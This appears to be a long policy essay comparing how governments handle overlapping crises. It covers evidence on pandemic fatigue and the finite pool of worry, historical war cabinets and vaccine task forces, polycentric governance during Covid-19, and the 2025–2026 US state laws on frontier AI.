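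US figures look more dramatic. ContagionLive's *Drop in Adherence to Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Reflects Pandemic Fatigue* reports a survey in which the share of people staying at home except for essential activities or exercise fell from 79.6% to 41.1%, while the share wearing masks rose from 39.2% to 88.6%. But many states lifted their stay-at-home orders during 2020, so some of the people who started going out were now allowed to.

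Distancing declined less in countries where more people trust one another. By the seventh month, distancing, measured by visits to shops and leisure venues, had fallen by 15.5 percentage points more in low-trust countries than in high-trust ones. Trust in institutions made no clear difference. Infections followed a similar pattern in the comparison of 177 countries. However, people in high-trust countries distanced less to begin with, so their distancing also had less room to fall.

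### Motivation and means

British politicians and advisers cited the public's expected fatigue at least three times in 2020: to delay restrictions in March, to put off a short lockdown in October and to loosen the rules for Christmas. In January 2021 the psychologists Reicher and Drury argued in *Pandemic fatigue?* that fatigue was the wrong description of how people were behaving. They reported that about 90% or more followed the rules on hygiene, distancing and masks most of the time. In a poll that month, 85% of the public supported the new lockdown and 77% thought it should have come sooner. Reicher and Drury suggested that people believed others were breaking the rules because news coverage focuses on violations such as house parties.

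Self-isolation was the exception, with only about 18% of people who had the virus, or had been in contact with someone who did, isolating as they should. Reicher and Drury blame a lack of means, since isolating requires an income, enough space and somebody to do the shopping. In the first lockdown, the most deprived people were six times more likely to leave home than the most affluent, although they were just as motivated to stay in. New York offered people money, hotel rooms, food and pet care, and as many as 95% isolated.

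The contrast with New York is striking, but it doesn't come from an experiment. The 95% figure is based partly on a personal communication from an adviser to the city's mayor, and people who accept a hotel room may be unusually willing to isolate. The finding that poorer people were as motivated as richer ones supports the argument better.

The 90% figure and the decline across 14 countries can both be true, though they seem to conflict. If 68 people in every 100 move from the top answer on a five-point scale to the second, the average falls by 0.68 points, yet all of them may still be distancing most of the time. So whether compliance "stayed high" depends on whether researchers count the people who mostly comply or measure how strictly people comply.

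Lack of money explains who distanced less better than it explains why distancing declined. Low-income countries distanced less from the start, as this explanation would predict. But after adjusting for the rules, the phone data show visits to shops and leisure venues rising by 21.5 percentage points in high-income countries and 14.7 in low-income ones. Unemployed people's distancing also did not decline noticeably faster than that of people with jobs. If lack of money had been the main cause of the decline, distancing should have fallen fastest in poor countries and among the unemployed.

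### Fatigue and discontent with governments

Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic*, measured fatigue as people's feeling that they could not keep up with the restrictions. They surveyed 49,116 people in seven European countries and the United States from September 2020 to July 2021. Fatigue rose over time and with stricter rules, and fell when more people were dying. It was also associated with many kinds of discontent, including support for protests and conspiratorial thinking.

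Some of the data came from panels, which interview the same people repeatedly. In Aarhus University's *Pandemic fatigue fuelled political mistrust across Europe and the United States*, Jørgensen says that "fatigue is a direct cause of political discontent". Panels make this more credible because they rule out fixed differences between people, such as some people always being gloomier. But they don't rule out other changes in a person's life, such as losing a job, which could make someone both more tired of the restrictions and angrier with the government. Political discontent could also cause fatigue, since people who lose faith in a government may find its rules harder to bear.

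*The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* compared individuals' answers over time in four Western democracies. Support for the political system fell, but support for democracy did not, and there was no sign that people's solidarity with one another decreased. People were more likely to believe and share misinformation when they felt more burdened. One crisis could therefore make the next one harder to handle, since damage to shared knowledge weakens the response to almost every other challenge.

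Michael Bang Petersen, who led the Aarhus research, suggests that governments should tighten and loosen restrictions as needed, instead of holding them constant, to stop fatigue from building up. But Petherick and colleagues point to studies showing that breaks from an unpleasant experience can interrupt people's adjustment to it and make the whole experience worse. Alternating rules would also require more decisions from ministers, so even if Petersen is right, the policy would reduce some public fatigue but increase the government's workload.

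### Tiredness or a change in the danger

By the summer of 2020, restrictions had lasted longer than in the spring and, in many countries, deaths had fallen. People might have distanced less because they were tired or because they were safer, and a graph of behaviour over time would look the same either way.

The autumn was a better test because deaths rose again in many countries. Distancing should have declined further if people were simply tired, but recovered if they were responding to danger. Petherick and colleagues found that it recovered by only 15% to 19% of the earlier decline. When they adjusted for the trend in deaths, the temperature and Google searches for "COVID", the recovery shrank to between 5% and 13%, and most of the decline remained. The death toll therefore seems to explain much of the recovery but not most of the decline.

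This still doesn't show that tiredness caused the rest. The same number of deaths may have frightened people less in October than in March, once they knew more about who was at risk and how to go out fairly safely. People with chronic illnesses relaxed their distancing less than others did, which suggests that danger affected behavior. Weaker enforcement could also have produced a similar decline. The surveys did not measure tiredness or track how much risk people felt over time, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

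Vaccination later made it harder to attribute a decline in precautions to fatigue. *Adherence to infection prevention measures and vaccine uptake among pregnant women* reports that precautions declined among pregnant women and new mothers in Sweden. It suggests that fatigue may explain the decline, but also that by December 2021 many participants may have felt less need for precautions because vaccines were widely available.

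Even a direct question about fatigue may measure more than tiredness. In the eight-country surveys, people reported less fatigue when more people were dying, but a rise in deaths should not make an exhausted person less tired. Some respondents who said they could not keep up with the rules may have meant that the rules no longer seemed worth the effort. In the Netherlands, *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* followed 20,475 people from December 2020 to March 2022. Their support for most measures rose and fell roughly with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of policy, while their adherence was mostly stable.

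Experiments can separate the two explanations by varying one factor while the danger stays the same. In an online experiment with 1,584 people, *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* manipulated the loss of motivation that is part of fatigue and found that it lowered people's intention to take precautions. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* cites a German experiment in which people found longer lockdowns less acceptable, while a lockdown's extent and flexibility made little difference. These results show that fatigue can matter, but they concern intentions and imagined lockdowns, and people are often poor at predicting how well they will adapt to hardship.

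People in many countries reduced their distancing during 2020 by more than changes in the rules can explain. How much of this came from tiredness is unknown.

### Is there a finite pool of worry?

Nearly all of this research concerns one long crisis. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis applies more directly to simultaneous crises, because it says that people worry less about one danger as their other worries grow. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed it in 1997 to explain changes in environmental concern. If she was right, a frightening cyberattack could reduce public support for work on pandemics even if the government had enough staff for both.

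Studies after the 2008 recession seemed to support the hypothesis, because economic worries appeared to displace concern about climate change. The pandemic provided a harder test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Three of the four measures of climate change's perceived seriousness did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, a very small effect (0.09 standard deviations). People became slightly more convinced that climate change was real.

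The respondents were almost evenly split on whether Covid-19 (43%) or climate change (42%) was the bigger threat to the future of the UK. For the world as a whole, 55% chose climate change and 33% Covid-19.

However, people talked about climate change much less. In about 124 million tweets from the UK, the share that included the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. An increase in tweets about Covid-19 can't easily explain such a large fall on its own. If the number of climate tweets had stayed the same, the total number of tweets would have had to more than double to lower their share this much. Another possible reason is that the pandemic stopped mass protests, which left less climate news to discuss.

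The survey has weaknesses too. It asked what people believed about climate change, not how often they worried about it. It also had no comparison group that had avoided the pandemic. Climate protests and the Australian wildfires might have raised concern as much as Covid-19 lowered it, although Evensen and colleagues found that views changed no differently among people who had heard of these events than among others.

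They suggest that climate change may have become a permanent part of many people's pool of worry. If so, another crisis would be less likely to crowd out worry about familiar dangers than worry about new ones, such as an AI-related danger that appeared during that crisis. The wider evidence is mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, cites some studies in which climate worry fell during the pandemic or armed conflicts, and others that don't support the hypothesis.

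Politicians face little daily pressure to act on a danger that the public considers serious but is not talking about, even though people may tell pollsters they support action. The study of the Olympics and American disaster relief suggests that such pressure affects what governments do.

### News avoidance

People who avoid the news may be slow to learn about a new danger, even one that would worry them. The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford surveyed 97,520 people in 48 markets for its 2026 *Digital News Report*, and 42% said they sometimes or often actively try to avoid the news. That is much higher than the 29% in 2017, when the survey covered fewer countries, but about the same as in 2025. In 46 markets, the share of people who were very or extremely interested in the news fell from 59% in 2021 to just under 46% in 2026.

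The year's biggest changes suggest that a crisis can drive people away from news about it. News avoidance rose by seven percentage points in Denmark, where the survey took place during the dispute over Greenland's future as a Danish territory. But it rose by nine points in Norway, where the media were also covering two scandals involving the crown princess, so saturation coverage of any story might have this effect. The Reuters Institute thinks the Greenland crisis probably contributed in both countries, but the survey did not test this.

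These figures are also weak evidence of how much people know. Someone who sometimes turns off the news because it is depressing may still hear about a banking panic within minutes. People who avoid the news most of the time would be the hardest to reach, but the 42% combines them with everyone who avoids it sometimes.

### Repeated warnings about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best test of whether worries about AI compete with one another. In three experiments, 10,800 people were randomly assigned to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks raised concern about those risks without reducing concern about present harms such as bias. This is evidence against a finite pool of worry, at least within the subject of AI, but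 participants read the headlines in one sitting, so the experiments can't show how people respond to repeated warnings over time.

Surveys over several years have the same problem as the studies of distancing. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025. More warnings after 2023 did not bring a further rise. People may have stopped listening, or the warnings may have kept concern from falling as AI became familiar and useful. AI also changed a great deal in those years, so we can't tell from the trend which explanation is right.

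No published experiment appears to have given people AI warnings over several months and measured whether the later ones had less effect. Such an experiment would need to vary both the number of warnings and what happened after each one. Boris Johnson's complacency about Covid-19, after earlier health emergencies had spared Britain, suggests that people may learn to discount alarms that come to nothing. Even a source whose probabilities are accurate will issue many such alarms. If an agency issues ten independent warnings, each correctly giving a 10% chance of disaster, there is a 35% chance that no disaster happens, and the public could easily conclude that the agency was wrong ten times.

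## Delegation, task forces and war cabinets compared

A leader who is close to full load can greatly shorten delays by delegating even a little work, but the gain depends on how much of that work comes back. In March 2020, Boris Johnson delegated decisions to four ministerial groups, but many of the hardest ones came back to him.

| Design | Who decides | What leaders hand down | What comes back up | How it ends |
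|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small war cabinet | A few senior ministers, mostly without departments | Running departments; most home affairs | Strategy; quarrels between departments | The prime minister restores the full cabinet |
| Task force with one goal | A chief with staff and money | Choosing options, negotiating, delivery | Large spending; clashes with other work | It closes, and a department takes over what is left |
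| Pre-agreed trigger | Legislators or regulators, in advance | The decision to act in each case | Cases the rule doesn't fit | Automatically, when conditions recover |

A prime minister can set up a war cabinet or task force within days, but Britain took decades to move decisions permanently to independent agencies.

### Lloyd George's war cabinet

When David Lloyd George became prime minister in December 1916, during the First World War, he replaced a Cabinet of 23 with one of five. The Spectator (1916) reported that even the ministers for the navy, the army and munitions had lost their Cabinet seats. It explained the principle that nobody can run a department effectively and also attend to the government's work as a whole. Of the five, only Andrew Bonar Law, the chancellor of the exchequer, ran a department.

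The War Cabinet met daily from the start, according to Papers Past's *'War Cabinet' at Work*, a newspaper report from that week. It met more than 300 times in 1917. Other ministers and officers attended when a matter concerned them, as the heads of the army and navy did at the first meeting.

Before then, nobody had systematically recorded what the Cabinet decided. The nearest thing to minutes was a letter from the prime minister to the monarch, according to *9 December 1916* (2016), a British government history. Lloyd George gave the job to Sir Maurice Hankey, who soon had ten assistant secretaries. They prepared agendas, circulated papers, recorded decisions and sent them to the departments that had to act. This probably saved decision time, because ministers had less need to reopen matters they remembered differently.

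The effect on the war is less clear. Naylor (2009), in *The Establishment of the Cabinet Secretariat*, argues that Lloyd George changed the style of administration more than the content of policy. He could not replace the head of the army until 1918, and did not dare remove Sir Douglas Haig, who commanded the British forces in France. In the summer of 1917 ministers spent weeks questioning Haig's plan for an offensive near Ypres, then let it go ahead. Britain and its empire suffered roughly a quarter of a million casualties in the battle, usually known as Passchendaele. Ministers had already given the plan plenty of attention, so more bandwidth would not obviously have helped.

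Small size was not enough either. Lloyd George's predecessor, Herbert Asquith, had also used small war committees, but the full Cabinet could reopen their decisions. The political theorist Laski thought Lloyd George's 1916 war cabinet succeeded partly because Bonar Law was loyal and the members had no party differences to fight over. By 1918 even this cabinet had too much domestic business, and it set up a Home Affairs Committee to handle some of it. The full Cabinet returned in 1919.

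### Churchill's committees

Neville Chamberlain's war cabinet had nine members at the start of the Second World War, five of whom ran departments. Winston Churchill cut the number to five in May 1940 and made himself minister of defence. This smaller cabinet met several times a day during the fall of France, when ministers argued over whether to explore peace terms. By October it had grown to eight members, several with departments of their own.

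Churchill's committees did more to reduce the load than the size of his war cabinet did. He dealt with military matters mainly through the chiefs of staff and a defence committee. Home affairs went at first to several overlapping committees, which was clumsy, and then increasingly to the Lord President's Committee. Under Sir John Anderson, a former civil servant, it settled most disputes about food, fuel, prices and labour without referring them to the war cabinet.

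Anderson's committee covered nearly the whole home front, whereas each of Johnson's groups in 2020 covered a single area. This is probably one reason fewer decisions came back to Churchill than to Johnson. Churchill also cared much more about strategy than about home affairs, which he was happy to leave to Anderson. A prime minister with different interests might have interfered more.

### The vaccine task forces

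With a task force, leaders keep their ordinary cabinet and move one problem out of it. The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. Its goal was to produce 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). The secretaries of health and defence co-chaired it and put officials in charge of vaccine development, supply and three other areas, with the power to release money quickly and drop weaker candidates. The government also paid for mass production before trials had finished, and accepted that some of the money would be wasted.

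Americans received the first shots on 14 December, seven months after the announcement. By the end of January companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the target. GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022) reports that by September 2021 the government had acquired over 673 million doses of three authorised vaccines and committed at least $29.8 billion to the programme.

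Britain's Vaccine Taskforce began in the spring of 2020 as a small team of civil servants. Kate Bingham, the biotechnology investor who became its chair, wrote in her statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the team had little expertise in the pharmaceutical industry. She took the job only on several conditions, including a direct line to the prime minister. She expected ministers and officials to interfere because the business and health departments were at odds. She told the inquiry on 21 January 2025 that the direct line was "worth its weight in gold".

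Officials had already ranked the taskforce's goals in *Vaccine Taskforce Aims* (2020), putting vaccination of the population first and allowing work on Britain's long-term vaccine industry only where it complemented that aim. A ranking like this lets a team resolve conflicts between goals without asking a minister. The chair and her colleagues then narrowed about 200 candidates to seven and negotiated with the companies. The taskforce had an initial budget of £5.2 billion, but four ministers had to approve every vaccine deal and any manufacturing spending above £70 million. On 8 December 2020, Britain gave the first approved dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine outside a trial.

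*A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*, the government's own assessment, credits this structure with speeding up decisions. Britain signed with Pfizer on 20 July 2020 and the EU on 11 November, which is consistent with this, but the EU was buying for 27 countries, and that may also explain the gap.

### Luck and the bias of success stories

The British planners gave each vaccine a 5% to 10% chance of proving safe and effective. If the seven candidates were independent, the chance that at least one would work was between 30% and 52%, so a well-run taskforce could easily have ended with nothing. All seven eventually won British approval, but the planners would have looked far less impressive if the vaccines had done only as well as forecast.

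Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* praises the taskforces but also credits decades of earlier research, existing scientific networks and flexible regulators. Pfizer paid for its own vaccine research, though the American government guaranteed it a customer by promising to buy the doses.

A similar arrangement failed in the same months. In May 2020 Johnson put Dido Harding, a former telecoms executive, in charge of NHS Test and Trace, which was supposed to find infected people and their contacts. She too came from outside the civil service, reported to the prime minister and had a large budget, up to £37 billion over two years. In March 2021 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found no clear evidence that the programme had made a measurable difference to the pandemic.

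This doesn't prove that Harding's programme made no difference, because infections would have changed for many other reasons. But the contrast with Bingham's taskforce suggests that outside leadership, money and direct access to the top of government are not enough. Bingham needed contracts with a few companies, while Harding needed millions of people to answer the phone and then stay at home, which many could not afford to do. Task forces are probably better suited to problems that a government can solve by buying something, such as better protective equipment against pathogens, than to problems that require wide public cooperation.

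### Rules that act without a meeting

A trigger agreed in advance takes up no decision time during the crisis. In the United States, a state's unemployed workers can get up to 13 extra weeks of benefits, without new action by Congress, when the state's insured unemployment rate reaches 5% and is at least 120% of the average for the same period in the previous two years. The extra weeks stop when the state no longer meets those conditions.

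The rule also shows how a trigger can go wrong. If the rate doubles from 3% to 6% and stays there, it is at first twice the earlier average. After two years the earlier average is also 6%, so the benefits stop even though unemployment has not fallen. This became a problem after the 2008 financial crisis, and in December 2010 Congress had to let states compare the rate with three earlier years.

A bad trigger can worsen the event it is meant to contain. American stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and they did so four times in March 2020. In January 2016, China introduced a similar rule that paused trading at 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and regulators then suspended it.

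A trigger needs a number that people trust and that moves early enough. The unemployment rate would work if AI destroyed many jobs, but a government would have no comparable number for detecting that a small group was preparing to seize power. Someone also has to design the rule beforehand, and busy governments put off work that has no deadline.

### What delegation costs

Warp Speed drew in 76 military staff and hundreds of health officials. It also used scarce factory capacity to fill vaccine vials, which left less for other life-saving medicines. Britain's science department acknowledged to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that giving priority to vaccines and treatments involved "difficult trade-offs". None of these accounts measures how much other work suffered, so the usual figures for the task forces' cost are probably too low.

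Delegates also have to coordinate with one another. Two vaccine companies told GAO that they had to give the same information to several agencies and were unsure who in government was responsible for decisions, although this improved. Speed also weakened accountability. Officials used flexible agreements that are exempt from many procurement rules, and they did not record all spending correctly in the federal database.

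Emergency powers may also outlast the emergency. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grows abruptly during wars and depressions and then shrinks only part of the way back, because officials and beneficiaries defend the new programmes and voters get used to them. He called this the ratchet effect. Powers can therefore accumulate from one crisis to the next. Overlapping crises could make the effect stronger, because there would be no calm period in which to repeal anything.

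Some of the American government's expansion during the Second World War was reversed, and some of it lasted. Federal spending rose from about 10% of national output in 1940 to over 40% in 1944, then fell to about 12% by 1948. *The War Agencies of the Executive Branch of the Federal Government*, an official list, gives closing dates for many wartime bodies, such as the Censorship Policy Board, which ended in September 1945. But closing an agency doesn't always end its work, and when the Central Administrative Services closed in 1944, other agencies took over its functions. Employers also still deduct income tax from wages, a practice that became general in 1943.

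Gary Anderson reviewed the book favourably but thought that starting around 1900 limited comparisons over longer periods. Another objection is that governments also grow in quiet times, as populations age and richer voters want more public services. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest welfare states in Europe. Crises probably explain the timing of some government powers better than the total size of government.

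The vaccine programmes had nearly the opposite problem. The agreement behind Warp Speed was due to end in January 2021, and the two departments had to extend it until they closed the partnership that December. *Maintaining Warp Speed* (O'Leary, Barnes-Weise and colleagues, 2023) argues that the effort was temporary, reactive and limited to Covid-19, and that work on next-generation vaccines slowed as a result. GAO found that the health department had identified gaps in its workforce but had no strategy for filling them. A government can keep a legal power at almost no cost, but it has to pay experts every year, so after an emergency it may keep the powers and lose the expertise. Hankey's secretariat, by contrast, survived a proposal to merge it into the Treasury and became the Cabinet Office.

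### Ten task forces at once

Bingham's direct access to Johnson worked partly because few other people had it. Officials briefed Johnson on vaccines every week during the pandemic, and the health secretary held daily meetings about them. With ten such programmes, the prime minister would need ten briefings a week, and a minister responsible for several programmes would have little time for anything else.

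Britain had some experience of this with only two programmes, one for Covid-19 vaccines and one for treatments. In a closing statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), a lawyer for one of the participating groups said vaccines had received "the highest possible priority, independence and funding", while the work on treatments was slower and more bureaucratic. The lawyer was arguing on behalf of clients, and treatments may simply have been harder to find. Even so, a government running ten such programmes could not give them all the highest priority.

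The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the number of task forces. Five task forces form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. Suppose each task force sends the leader one matter every two weeks, and every ten weeks each pair has a dispute that only the leader can settle. The leader then receives 3.5 matters a week from five task forces, 9.5 from ten, and 11 from eleven. A leader who can decide ten a week would settle each matter in about a day with five task forces and in two weeks with ten, but with eleven the backlog would keep growing.

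These rates are invented, and task forces that share no staff or suppliers would rarely clash. But having someone below the leader settle disputes could make a large difference. If that person settled four disputes in five, ten task forces would send the leader only 5.9 matters a week, and the average time to a decision would fall to under two days.

The United States had a similar problem in the Second World War. By 1942 so many military orders had top priority that factories could no longer use the rating to decide what to make first. President Roosevelt also appointed "czars" with broad powers over single problems. The rubber czar, William Jeffers, had to replace natural rubber after Japan captured most of the world's supply, and American output of synthetic rubber rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. But his factories needed the same valves and heat exchangers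 as the plants making aviation fuel and the yards building escort ships, so his success delayed other programmes the war depended on.

Roosevelt responded in May 1943 by creating the Office of War Mobilization under James Byrnes, a former Supreme Court justice, to unify the agencies' work and settle "controversies" between them. A news report from that week, kept by the National Library of New Zealand, lists five czars who came under Byrnes, including those for war production, manpower and oil. Byrnes became known as the "assistant president". The war production czar, Donald Nelson, is often called a failure. He had sweeping formal authority, but he let the army and navy keep their own purchasing and then could not control what they ordered.

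The US government also reduced the number of disputes that needed settling. From 1943 it gave each major programme a fixed quantity of steel, copper and aluminium, so a programme that wanted to make more of one product had to make less of another. From late 1942 Britain's war cabinet similarly divided the available workers among the armed forces and the main industries, and this single decision replaced many arguments about individual factories.

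Britain had learned why this was needed from its own single-goal effort. Lord Beaverbrook became minister of aircraft production in May 1940, and monthly output of fighters rose from 256 in April to 496 in July. Some of the increase came from seizing materials and machine tools meant for others, and some came from factories that the Air Ministry had planned before the war. His methods may have been right for the summer of 1940, when Britain could have lost the war, but several ministers using them at once would have kept taking supplies from one another.

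These examples come from countries that won, which makes their arrangements look better than they may have been. Nazi Germany also relied on commissioners with special powers. From 1936 Hermann Göring had authority over raw materials and much of the economy, but the armed forces and rival agencies kept competing for steel and labour. Albert Speer had to rebuild the system in 1942. American industry was also so large that the country could tolerate a good deal of waste.

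Governments have run several urgent programmes at once, and they coped better once they had someone to settle disputes between them and fixed shares of scarce supplies. Both solutions were easier to apply in wartime. Byrnes could ask whether a valve would do more to win the war in a rubber plant or a fuel plant. An official dividing AI specialists between preventing engineered pandemics and deciding what rights digital minds should have would have no such common measure, so more disputes would probably reach the leader.

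## Central direction compared with many decision centres

Task forces and war cabinets redistribute work within one government, but the hardest decisions still tend to reach one leader. In a polycentric response, many decision centres act with some independence and adjust to one another. States, cities and regulators settle matters without referring them to a central leader.

The political scientist Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues introduced the idea in 1961, when critics thought American metropolitan areas had too many overlapping governments to work properly. Elinor Ostrom, his wife and collaborator, quotes their definition: "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". In their view, the centres would work as a system only if they took account of one another when competing, made agreements, or had "central mechanisms to resolve conflicts".

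Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, adds that people often take costly action for a common good without orders from above, but mainly when they understand the problem, know who else is involved and trust that most others are doing their share. She also wanted larger governing units to deal with local tyrants and with places that contribute nothing.

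Her best evidence comes from policing. Her group compared departments that served similar neighbourhoods in the same metropolitan area, and never found a large department that outperformed the smaller ones in direct services to citizens. A later study of 80 metropolitan areas found that two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. But bad policing in one suburb does limited harm to the next, while a badly run laboratory can do serious harm well beyond its own area. Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues warn in *Empirical Research on Polycentric Governance* that people often assume polycentric governance is effective, although the research still has critical gaps.

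### What many centres do to the load

A leader who can decide ten matters a week and receives twelve falls steadily behind. If three such leaders take four matters each, the average matter is decided in little more than a day. This works only if the matters can be divided. If each leader has to decide the same twelve problems, all three fall behind. A pandemic is more like the second case, because every governor has to decide when to close schools.

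Duplication has a different benefit, because centres working on the same problem can try different measures and copy one that works. If five centres each try a different measure, and each measure has an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 83%. Centres can reduce the load by dividing problems among themselves, or learn more by working on the same one, but it is hard to do both with a single problem.

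The centres also have to make their own decisions. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland failed to do this in early 2020, when they relied on the UK government to lead.

A single centre can pool scarce supplies. If two regions each need 100 ventilators at the peak of an outbreak, and the peaks come in different months, a shared stock of 100 is enough for both. A single centre can also stop harm from moving across borders. Ostrom calls this problem leakage and gives the example of European limits on carbon emissions, which may have pushed some production to countries with weaker rules.

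### Federal and unitary states in the pandemic

American states lost the advantage of pooling in the spring of 2020. *The strength of a weak centre* recounts that Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York publicly asked for federal help in March because states lacked the capacity to respond alone. President Trump told governors to obtain their own medical supplies. Cuomo then suggested that state and federal authorities were competing for the same shipments, and compared it to bidding on eBay. Such competition raises prices but does little in the short run to increase the number of ventilators.

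The states partly fixed this themselves. In April California lent 500 ventilators to the national stockpile for use in places that needed them more, and in May seven north-eastern states agreed to buy equipment together. The Ostroms expected this kind of adjustment, but it came after the worst weeks in New York.

Kuhn and Morlino (2021), in *Decentralisation in Times of Crisis*, compared Germany and Italy during the Covid-19 pandemic by analysing laws, political decisions and national news coverage from March to August 2020. They found less legal and political tension between levels of government in Germany, even though its 16 states have more power than Italy's regions and each has its own health ministry alongside the federal one. They attribute the difference to Germany's institutions and political culture. The study did not measure infections or deaths, and it ends before the second wave.

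A polycentric system can also have a bandwidth problem if every centre has to agree, because reaching agreement takes up leaders' time. Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, met regularly with the 16 state premiers. One meeting in March 2021 lasted about twelve hours, or roughly 200 hours of leaders' time in total. It produced a plan for an Easter shutdown, which Merkel withdrew the day after announcing it.

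In March 2020 the Swiss federal government took over powers that normally belong to the country's 26 cantons, and in June it returned most of those powers. When infections surged that autumn, most French-speaking cantons closed their restaurants in early November, while most German-speaking ones kept them open. Infections then fell faster in the French-speaking cantons, but the outbreak had been worse there, so people may have become more careful anyway. Even if the closures worked, the other cantons were slow to copy them, and in late December the federal government ordered restaurants closed nationwide, with exceptions.

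Comparisons of more countries reach different conclusions. *Thinking politically about intersectoral action* links the autonomy of Australia's states to fewer cases and deaths, and notes that Australia set up a National Cabinet to coordinate them. But in Nigeria, conflicting federal and state rules caused friction. *A deconvolution approach to modelling surges in COVID-19 cases and deaths* uses second-wave data from Israel, Canada and Germany to suggest that decentralised governments may do worse because they lack decisive policy and timely health data. That study covers only three countries, so almost any other difference between them could explain the result.

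A review, *Governance in Crisis*, cites a comparison in which Germany, South Korea and Australia did well and the United States and the United Kingdom did badly. Both groups include federal countries (Germany, Australia and the United States) and non-federal ones (South Korea and the United Kingdom), so a federal constitution doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures. Central control did not guarantee early action either. *Application of the Policy Regime Framework to understand COVID-19 policy response* cites research attributing China's poor early warning to its strict hierarchy.

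Countries are hard to compare partly because knowing that a country is federal doesn't tell us much about who made its decisions. Switzerland is federal but was run from the centre for three months. France had one strategy and the German states had several, yet *The Early Stage of the COVID-19 Outbreak in Tunisia, France, and Germany* found that the national plans used similar measures. Federal countries also differ from unitary ones in size, wealth and trust, and Australia could close its borders more easily than Germany could. The evidence doesn't support a general preference for central direction or for many decision centres, but it does suggest that shared buying and a place to settle disputes help when there are many centres.

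### Three state laws for the same AI developers

Between September 2025 and July 2026, three American states passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful models. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents to the state.

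| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes "an emerging patchwork" of state rules. So far the rules are mostly compatible. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports. From January, a company that identifies a serious incident will have to tell New York and Illinois within three days, and can send California much the same report twelve days before California's deadline. Overlapping duties add little work when meeting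 the strictest one also satisfies the others. The burden would be far greater if one state required something that another prohibited.

State AI laws converged without direction from a national authority. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York thought her legislature's bill was too vague and negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares these laws with failed bills and European rules. California's governor had vetoed an earlier bill that required developers to be able to shut down their models, and later state bills omitted that requirement. Legislators in California and New York proposed compulsory outside evaluations and then removed them. Illinois kept its audit requirement,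 so other states will be able to see how well it works.

CSIS attributes the convergence partly to the same companies, academics and campaigners taking part in each debate. Similar laws are easier to follow, but they can share a mistake. As of May 2026, outside estimates put only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 above 10²⁶ operations. The list did not include Mythos, the Anthropic model whose ability to find software flaws had alarmed the White House in April. The true number may be higher, because companies don't always publish the figures. But if the threshold misses dangerous models, all three laws will miss them, and having three laws instead of one will give little extra protection.

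### The dispute with Washington

States passed AI laws while the federal government was trying to stop them. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported another attempt that November. In December President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. New York Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the RAISE Act, the first major state AI law after the order, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

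The debate then turned to pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would set national rules on transparency and audits in exchange for a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating" AI development. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework yet proposed but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He expects courts to read the block broadly, so it would override some child-safety rules as well as stronger state laws that might otherwise pass by 2029.

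In July the sponsors and others introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, to set uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases welcomed its narrower pre-emption. By September, Congress had stalled, according to CBS News (*As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Lawfare, 7 December 2026), the patchwork will probably survive the change, but a federal standard is now possible.

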